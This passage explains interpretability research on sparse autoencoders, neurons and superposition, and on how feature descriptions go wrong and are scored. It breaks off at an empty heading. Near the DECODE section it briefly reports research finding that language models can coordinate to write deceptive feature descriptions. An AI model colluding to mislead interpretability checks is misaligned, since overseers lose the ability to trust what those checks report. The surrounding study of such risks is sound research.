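An SAE's dictionary would not describe the whole layer even if every feature in it were readable. The original activation x is the sum of the SAE's copy x̂ and an error e, which no feature describes. Researchers call this error the "dark matter" of SAEs.

Small errors in an SAE's copy of a layer's activations can make a language model much worse at predicting text when the copy replaces the original. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that making this replacement at one layer, with one of the best SAEs of the time, usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, which may make the predictions even worse.

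The usual way of reporting results made this easy to miss. Suppose a model's loss (its average prediction penalty) is 2.0, rises to 10 when researchers set a layer's activations to zero, and is 2.4 when they insert the SAE's copy instead. The SAE has "recovered" 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%, but a model with a loss of 2.4 can be much weaker than one with a loss of 2.0. Leo Gao and Neel Nanda, who also research SAEs, broadly agreed with Bushnaq. Gao said that such scores are misleadingly high, and Nanda added that converting loss into compute is difficult in practice.

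Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may not solve the problem. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. They could also predict about half of the reconstruction error from the original activation with a simple linear function, so much of the error is not random noise.

Researchers can keep the error from spoiling an experiment by adding it back. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula for changing a feature's activation from z to z′ in this way:

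```
x′ = x̂′ + e = x + D(z′ − z)
```

The edit now changes only the chosen feature's contribution. But later layers still use the error term e, so a circuit built from SAE features has to include e, which nobody has described.

### The case for going back to neurons

Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Neurons in models like Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, can take negative as well as positive values, and the two signs may mean different things. He counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting poles instead of neurons raises the single-job share a little, since a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as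 two poles with one job each.

Cammarata's other main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 in which early interpretability researchers found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He updated its architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that ordinary design faults made the original network's later layers messy, and that weak tools made them look even messier.

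One of those tools searches for an artificial image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains that it misled people because InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that the search tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. The best-known polysemantic neuron seemed to respond to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. With better tools, Cammarata's team found that it responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The new description fits the old examples as well as images that "cats and cars" would not have predicted.

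Cammarata also takes back one of his own findings. In *Zoom In* (2020), he, Chris Olah and colleagues described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to read, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高's description of the new experiments, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs, and their output feeds into separate circuits for recognising dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like the one in *Zoom In*.

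### How one neuron comes to have several meanings

Cammarata thinks most of the polysemanticity that remains comes from what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, and during training it comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. In one language model, a neuron for "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things.

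This explanation is easy to overuse. People can link almost any two things through a few associations, so a chain that someone thinks of after seeing a neuron's examples is weak evidence that the neuron grew that way. Copies of the network saved during training are better evidence because they show whether "diy" came before "do it yourself". Cammarata says he can now watch neurons grow over training, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

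But knowing a neuron's history does not shorten an accurate description of it. Nobody told only that a neuron detects "iy" would expect it to respond to "do it yourself", so the description still has to list such offshoots.

### Does this refute superposition?

Recursive generalization and superposition lead to different predictions about a network that runs short of neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, it should start to represent unrelated things with the same neurons. Cammarata trained versions of his updated InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones used coarser categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In a harsher test that 高 describes, his team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one for curves and rings had replaced ten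 detectors for curves at different angles.

These experiments count against superposition in image classifiers, but the second tests a layer that handles simple shapes. Superposition works best for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. Most of the names and facts that a language model must represent are rare.

Other researchers had mixed reactions to the essay, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered it little more than a hunch.

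Superposition could also exist in one part of a network but not another. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while researchers who study the residual stream still need SAEs or something like them.

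How much can be described also depends greatly on whether one looks at what activates a neuron or at what the neuron then does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking program and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John" (the program is called John the Ripper), which links two prompts that otherwise look unrelated. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

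### How many neurons it takes to predict one word

Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. So even if people can understand each neuron, they may need to examine many of them to explain one answer.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire tried to measure how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. When they kept the most strongly active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. By Bushnaq's reasoning, one would have to convert that rise into training compute to know how small it is.

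They then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into modes, each with its own role in the computation. Most neurons had only one mode or one that far outweighed the rest. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A group posting as inneratom-ai objected that the 7.8% came from a single model (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families they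 tested whose models are not divided into experts. In Goodfire's model, the 7.8% rises to about 18% when the count includes the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

If 3% of 286,000 neurons were unreadable, an account of how the model chose one token would leave about 8,600 neurons unexplained. Even if all of them were readable, someone would still have to work out how they combine. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, in his reply to Cammarata, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a person can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they produce an answer.

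### What such a percentage depends on

Cammarata considered leaving out an overall score, and included one only because early readers felt lost without a rough number. He asks people to treat it as a general guide. The score depends heavily on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks. For example, his team found a neuron for Donald Trump that also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

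The label of the Arabic-script feature was likewise almost always right where the feature was strongly active but mostly wrong where it was barely active. Cammarata's estimate was also higher for strong activations. When he counted only those, in small samples that he studied more closely, nearly 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

The result also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the same idiom in English and in Chinese could have one job or two. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to "Tornado". Whether it has one job depends on how rare a response must be before one ignores it. Errors in the tools can also lower the figure. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, and the tool had looked only at the text before each activation.

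How much of a network can be described may also depend on the choice of texts. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A neuron that seems to have one function in news articles may have another in computer code. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a reply to Goodfire by testingthewaters, points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models would behave in new and unexpected situations. A percentage that researchers measure on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

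Finally, even a readable neuron's description still has to be tested. Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles for which his audit could identify a main job, and inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to check the figure. Tigges and colleagues have already tested descriptions of the neurons they studied. Using only the descriptions, a model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active on a passage, and could write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. However, the 95% comes from a comparison with random text, most of which is unrelated to any given topic. For the Colorado neuron, a description as loose as "places in America" might do nearly as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for descriptions that also pass tests on hard cases, which for this neuron might be passages about Utah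 or Wyoming.

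## Why do annotators write convincing but wrong descriptions?

A wrong description usually fits the examples that the annotator, whether a person or a language model, read. The mistake tends to involve texts the annotator never saw or a question nobody thought to ask, so rechecking the description against the same examples will not reveal it.

### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

If a feature responds to two things and one of them accounts for most of its strongest examples, an annotator who reads only those examples will probably leave the other out of the description.

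In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to repeat the main results of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic researchers used SAEs to extract features from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Outsiders can't see that model's activations, so Ronge and his colleagues used Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of Llama's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature descriptions.

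The basic results held up. In layer 18, a feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Ronge and colleagues wrote sentences at four levels of relatedness to coffee, and the feature's activation rose with each level. They could also steer the model by strengthening or weakening the feature during text generation. Steering changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. It worked best in the middle layers, tended to produce chaotic text in early layers, and had little effect in late layers.

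A feature in layer 29 had an even simpler description, "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", which occurs in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". The word "coffee" is its own token, and the feature was inactive on the coffee terms in a passage about a café. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

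Strengthening the same feature made the model name coffee as its favourite drink. A researcher who ran only that experiment would have thought it confirmed the description.

Ronge and colleagues did not establish what caused the wrong description. One possible reason, given the usual procedure, is that most of the examples o4-mini read were probably about coffee, because people write about coffee far more often than about coffins. The description of another feature, "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", was wrong in a similar way. That feature also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and strengthening it made the model write "morning" repeatedly.

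Other descriptions named the right subject but missed the condition that activated the feature. One feature supposedly responded to "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Another, supposedly for climate change, was active on 97% of all tokens. Its strongest examples may well have concerned the climate, but an annotator could learn almost nothing from them about where else the feature was active.

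Descriptions can also suggest distinctions that the features do not make. Five features in layer 18 had descriptions that mentioned coffee, among them "references to cafes and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". For each feature, Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases that should best match its description, such as "barista" for café culture. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five sets.

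Some steering results were odd, and bad descriptions may or may not be the reason. A slight push on a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger push changed it to tennis. Steering with a feature for coffee's health effects produced coffee at one strength and tea at a slightly higher one. Ronge and colleagues picked individual cases to illustrate such problems, so their study shows that wrong descriptions are easy to find but doesn't measure how common they are.

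### One neuron, three meanings

Reading weaker examples as well as strong ones helps less if they all come from the same kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from novels. For each neuron they examined in the last layer, they read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

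On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. An annotator who saw only one of these collections would have found a clear, consistent pattern to describe. On average, the neurons studied showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

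Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. The sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and a simple classifier can tell which collection a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to share something, but what they share depends on the region.

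The northernmost towns in Norway are Arctic fishing ports, while those in Italy are German-speaking villages in the Alps. Someone who saw only one of these lists could describe a real pattern in it without describing what "north" means.

Some neurons did have a meaning that carried over between collections, but most patterns visible in one collection didn't hold in all four. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by how strongly a neuron responded, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. By chance, it would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in one collection and, if the collections were independent, for about one pair in 13 million in all four.

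The obvious remedy is to draw examples from several sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its descriptions may avoid the illusion because each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. It also studied only neurons that promote one particular next token, which are more likely to behave the same way everywhere. However, as the paper accepts, a mixed collection is no guarantee, because a neuron's strongest examples could still all come from one part of it.

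### Exceptions that nobody looks for

Even a varied set of examples where a feature is active cannot show where it should have been active but was not. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for such gaps by testing whether SAE features identify a word's first letter, which anyone can check.

In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell "short" and a linear classifier could read the word's first letter from the same activations. A second feature, which responded to "short" in its various forms, was active instead.

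This second feature's direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main feature's. But on the word "short" it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the model's activations. Removing it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed its small "starts with S" component, removing the rest had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

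Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "short" has two properties, "starts with S" and "is the word short". They lie at right angles and each has strength 1, and every direction in the dictionary has length 1. The SAE can then rebuild the activation perfectly in two ways:

```
two features:   "starts with S" active at 1
                "short" active at 1             penalty  λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

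one feature:    a direction halfway between
                the two, active at √2           penalty  λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ
```

Training penalises the second way less, so it favours a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one could occur only with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature failed to activate exactly when the specific one was present.

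Many concepts have special cases of this kind. A feature for American cities might not activate on New York if New York has its own feature. The Arabic-script feature often fails to activate on the prefix "al-", which looks like another example. The gap matters most to someone who wants to use a feature as a detector, for instance to catch deceptive behaviour, because the detector could miss one common form of deception even if its top examples all looked right.

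Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity did not get rid of it. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how to measure the absorption rate. A researcher trains a linear classifier to find the direction for a letter, identifies the SAE features that best detect the letter, and counts the cases those features miss. This works because the right answer is known in advance, whereas for a feature such as "sadness", someone would first have to decide which texts are sad.

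A concept can also be split across several features without any arbitrary gap, which is called feature splitting. One SAE had a feature for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". A person can describe both accurately, so this splitting does little harm unless an annotator finds only one of the two and describes it too broadly, as "starts with L".

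The opposite problem occurs when an SAE has too few features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE without room for two correlated features will mix part of one into the other. Suppose one feature occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with a second in another 10%, and the SAE has only one direction for both. If it represents the first feature alone, its average squared error is 0.10. If it mixes in about 30% as much of the second, the error falls to 0.07. Training to minimize reconstruction error therefore favors the mixture. If the two features tend not to occur together, the SAE subtracts some of the second instead.

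The researchers added a single new feature to a real SAE and continued training. The new feature responded to code that loads style sheets into web pages. The existing feature whose direction changed most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used for the same purpose. The old feature had apparently been carrying some of the style-sheet signal, so a description such as "the rel attribute" would have covered most of what it represented but missed that part.

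Hedging gets worse as SAEs get smaller, and absorption gets worse as they get larger. The researchers measured hedging in SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features and found it in all of them. So no SAE size reliably makes a simple description exactly right.

### Asking the wrong question

Sometimes the annotator has good evidence but searches it for the wrong concept. A well-known case involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's pieces. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. To test whether the model's activations contained the board position, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from those activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

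Linear probes did poorly, while nonlinear probes, which can learn more complicated functions, did well. Editing the activations using the nonlinear probes also changed which moves the model predicted, as it should if the model used the board. Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues asked a different question of the same model. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these worked very well. The model predicts moves for both sides in turn, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful to it than fixed colours:

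| Disc on the square | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | theirs |
| White | theirs | mine |

If *m* is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and *t* is 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, then a disc's colour is *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add up weighted values, and no weighted sum of *m* and *t* equals their product in all four cases. The first probes failed, and a simple code looked complicated, because the probes were trained to predict black or white instead of "mine" or "theirs".

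The first description was partly right, since the model represented the board and the nonlinear probes recovered it. This makes the case more worrying, because accurate predictions and a successful intervention both supported a description that missed a simpler structure in the model.

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for coining new words, attribute part of this problem to confirmation bias. Researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, so when they find something close to one, they tend to give it the familiar name and stop looking for differences. A coined name might make them more careful, but someone would still have had to think about what would help a network that plays both sides before trying "mine" and "theirs".

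### How easily do people find patterns?

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested the annotators. Each set they prepared contained the ten sentences that most activated a neuron, the ten furthest along a random direction in the space of activations, or ten drawn at random from one of the collections. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
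|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). Some of these patterns may be real, since ten sentences from the same collection often share a subject. But the annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another 40 patterns in 25 sets.

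When annotators reported a pattern in a random set, it covered about five of the ten sentences on average, compared with about seven for neurons. A reader who sees a description beside a few well-chosen examples would struggle to notice that difference.

The result for random directions is more troubling, because the annotators mostly agreed. The sentences they read were the ones furthest along the same direction, so they did have something in common, just as a country's northernmost towns do. Annotators can therefore agree on a real shared property, but their agreement cannot show that the network uses that direction. This result does not settle whether networks with entirely random weights produce equally convincing descriptions.

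### Habits of language-model explainers

Researchers now use language models to write most descriptions, since a single SAE can have tens of thousands of features. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report that these models often produce broad or generic summaries that miss what is particular about a feature. The description also depends heavily on the prompt and on which model writes it, so two researchers can get different descriptions of the same feature.

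A description that is too broad is hard to catch because the top examples still fit it. For instance, "belt" fit the top examples for a feature that responded to the idiom "under someone's belt". Explainers may also look for meaning when the pattern is in the spelling, as when they described the features for "coff" and "mor" in terms of a topic. People can make this mistake too. One expert who used a tool for checking descriptions said that "surface-level patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones".

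### Does it help to compare several explainers?

That expert took part in a study reported in *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). DECODE is a system that helps researchers find bad descriptions and work out whether the feature or the explainer caused the problem. It borrows an idea from the social sciences, where several people often interpret the same interviews independently and compare their results.

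Kim and colleagues collected descriptions of 16,384 SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each described every feature. Their program splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings and calculates a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each description is a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three match, 1/3 when two match and 0 when none match. Users see these groups beside 20 examples for each feature, including both weak and strong activations.

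Three interpretability researchers used the system for about two hours each. They first compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits, then judged whether the descriptions of individual features fitted the examples. When a description did not fit, they decided whether the explainers had missed a spelling pattern, missed a context pattern, or tried to describe a feature with no coherent pattern. Each researcher made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and a classifier extended these to the other features.

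Comparing descriptions in pairs revealed errors that were not visible in any single description. One feature responded to words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another responded only to "state". Each description looked right by itself, but reading them side by side showed that the first feature covered every "sta" word except "state".

After a classifier extended their judgements, the three researchers counted 45–51% of the features as well explained and another 43–46% as having no coherent pattern. If they are right, asking for better descriptions would not help much with the second group, because the examples contain nothing consistent to describe. The researchers disagreed far more about why explainers failed, with estimates of the number of features whose spelling pattern the explainers had missed ranging from 70 to 1,187.

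The researchers agreed moderately well on the few features that more than one of them had labelled by hand. Cohen's kappa was between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained.

Kim and colleagues also compared the labels with reference answers for 233 features. One of the researchers settled these answers after consulting labels from Claude Opus 4.8, so they are careful opinion rather than established truth. The comparison used macro-F1, which rewards finding a category's members and avoiding false ones, and weights rare and common categories equally. A perfect score is 1. Automatic scores alone reached 0.36, individual researchers with their classifiers reached 0.37–0.41, and all three together reached 0.62.

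Most of this gain came from replacing the classifiers' guesses with human judgements. The 233 features were those that at least one researcher had labelled by hand, so combining all three researchers' labels gave every feature a human judgement. That accounted for a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting accounted for 9. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people should look at the features themselves than that voting corrects their mistakes.

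Reading the consensus before the examples can also mislead people. One researcher who did this saw that the explainers had agreed on "missing" for one feature, looked for that word in the examples, found few matches and rejected the descriptions. The researcher later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the descriptions. The same researcher reversed two more judgements in this way. The other two researchers formed their own view of the examples first and did not have this problem, so Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before the consensus.

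A more serious objection is that the explainers may share a bias. Suppose each of three explainers is wrong about 20% of features. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together about 0.8% of the time. If they are wrong for the same reason, all three will be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the error look more trustworthy. Language models are trained on much of the same text and are often given similar examples, so shared errors are a real possibility. For instance, if three explainers were given mostly examples about coffee, they would probably all miss that a feature also responds to coffins.

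Kim and colleagues recognise this risk, so they add three automatic scores as a separate check. But Llama 3.1 70B both wrote one of the descriptions and acted as the scorer. Two of the three researchers also said the scores hardly influenced them, and the third consulted the scores but kept the original judgement every time. Kim and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Lermen and colleagues, who found that language models can coordinate to write deceptive descriptions, which agreement between explainers would not protect against.

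Giving explainers different evidence may help more than adding another explainer. Some could read weak activations or text from another collection, and others could read texts that resemble the top examples but don't activate the feature. Someone could also check whether a description fits unrelated features equally well, a test that Lamsiyah and colleagues call descriptive collision. They consider a description weakly supported if it rests only on selected active examples. For a feature described as "references to coffee", a passage about a funeral would have been a good hard case.

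## How are descriptions of features scored, and what do the scores measure?

A good description of a feature should let someone who has never seen the feature's activations predict where it will be active. Most scoring methods test this. The scorer, usually a language model but sometimes a person, reads the description and some texts, then predicts which texts or tokens activate the feature. The score measures how well these predictions match the real activations, so it depends on the scorer and the choice of texts as well as the description.

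### Predicting the activation of every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called simulation in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the study of GPT-2 XL behind the 1.7% estimate. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, go through the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and took the 20 that activated a neuron most. GPT-4 read examples from these, with the activation of each token, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then received the description with a text but no activations, and predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real and the predicted activations:

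```
r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)² )

a: real activation of a token         ā: average of all a
p: predicted activation of a token    p̄: average of all p
```

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Suppose a neuron responds to words that begin with "coff", and its description is "coffee". On the six words of "She drank coffee beside the coffin", its activations are 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and 8. A scorer who follows the description predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.69. Predicting 5 instead of 10 for "coffee" would give the same result, because the correlation does not depend on the scale of the predictions.

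More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, though OpenAI says most of these neurons "are not very interesting". Many neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random scoring, which combines the texts that activate a neuron most with random ones. Scores were generally higher with this method.

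The researchers checked the correlation against a slower test, in which they replaced a neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the model ran and measured how much its output changed. The correlation was a reasonable substitute on average, but Huang and colleagues found that a description can predict activations well and still fail to predict what changing them will do. The researchers were also concerned that GPT-4 might write descriptions that helped a second copy of GPT-4 in ways people could not follow, so they asked people to compare descriptions. People also preferred the ones with higher scores.

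Feldhus and Kopf point out that it is still hard to tell whether a high score reflects a good description or a simulator that is good at guessing which tokens tend to activate neurons. Giving the simulator another neuron's description would help distinguish the two.

### Asking yes-or-no questions instead

Simulation is expensive because a language model must produce a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper methods that use yes-or-no answers from the scorer. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, estimates that describing and scoring 1.5 million features would cost about $1,300 with these methods and about $200,000 with earlier ones.

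In detection, the scorer reads the description and five short texts, and decides for each text whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues illustrate both with a feature for the tight end, a position in American football. In detection, the scorer should accept a sentence about the Patriots' tight end and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, the scorer should reject a sentence about football coaches if the marked word is "about". A scorer given only the feature's general topic can therefore do well at detection but should do worse at fuzzing.

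Researchers often summarise the answers as balanced accuracy:

```
balanced accuracy = ½ × ( share of active texts that the scorer calls active
                        + share of inactive texts that the scorer calls inactive )
```

A scorer who always says "active" gets 0.5, and one who flips a coin gets the same on average. Paulo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no answers lose little information about SAE features. These features are inactive on most tokens, so most of the variation in their activations comes from whether they are active at all.

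Fuzzing, detection and simulation do not measure quite the same thing. Across 600 features, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.70 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. Scores also fell when Paulo and colleagues used a smaller model as the scorer. A detection score of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model gave it and how that model scored other descriptions.

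### Using people as scorers

People can also predict activations, even without a written description. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers images that strongly activated one unit of an image classifier, and others that pushed its activation strongly in the opposite direction. The workers then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. A unit's interpretability score was the share of correct choices, so guessing would score about 50%. The study compared nine image models and found that larger models were not easier to interpret.

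This experiment measures whether people can pick up a pattern from examples, so a badly worded description can't be the reason they fail. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* also scores SAE features without using descriptions, because an ordinary score makes it difficult to tell a poor feature from a poor description of a good one. The drawback is that this method can't test whether a particular label is right.

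When people judge written descriptions, researchers usually ask them whether a description fits the inputs that activate a unit most. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises this practice for ignoring weaker activations and inputs that fit the description but don't activate the unit. The study has people judge inputs from the whole range of activations and correlates their answers with the unit's activations. This would normally take far more judgements, but *Beyond Top Activations* reports that choosing the inputs carefully and combining noisy ratings statistically cut the cost about 40-fold.

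### How a wrong description can score 0.90

An invented example shows how much the choice of texts affects the score. A feature is active on words that begin with "coff", and an explainer has described it as "coffee". The scorer applies the description perfectly, calling a text active if it is about coffee and inactive otherwise. It judges ten short texts (windows) on which the feature is active and ten random windows on which it is not. None of the random windows mentions coffee.

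| Ten active windows | Ten inactive windows | Active windows judged correctly | Inactive windows judged correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 about coffee, 2 about coffins | Random | 8 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 5 about coffee, 5 about coffins | Random | 5 | 10 | 0.75 |
| 10 about coffee | Random | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 8 about coffee, 2 about coffins | About espresso or cafés, with no "coff" word | 8 | 0 | 0.40 |

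Every row uses the same feature and description. The first score is high because only two of the active windows are about coffins. If a researcher tests only the feature's strongest activations, and all of these are about coffee, the score is perfect.

A broader description would score just as well. "Hot drinks" scores 0.90 in the first row, since random windows rarely mention hot drinks either. "Food and drink" still scores 0.85 if one of the ten random windows is about lunch. A description can also be too narrow and score well. If the feature's strongest windows all come from reviews of coffee shops, "coffee shop reviews" scores 1.00 on those windows, although the feature is also active on recipes and news about coffee prices.

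The inactive windows in the last row are near-misses, which fit the description but do not activate the feature. They show that the feature does not respond to coffee as a topic. The correct description, "words that begin with 'coff'", scores 1.00 in all four rows, so only near-misses and texts about coffins can show that it is better than "coffee". But scores on near-misses are biased too. "Coffee" scores 0.40 in the last row, which is worse than guessing, even though it predicts this feature much better than guessing on ordinary text.

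Paulo and colleagues measured one of these effects in real SAEs. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the weaker activations than descriptions written from a mixed sample. To avoid rewarding descriptions that miss weaker activations, they drew ten active texts from each tenth of a feature's range of activation, along with 100 inactive ones. They also warn that mixed samples can lead explainers to write descriptions that are too vague to be useful.

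### Do the scores themselves pass a test?

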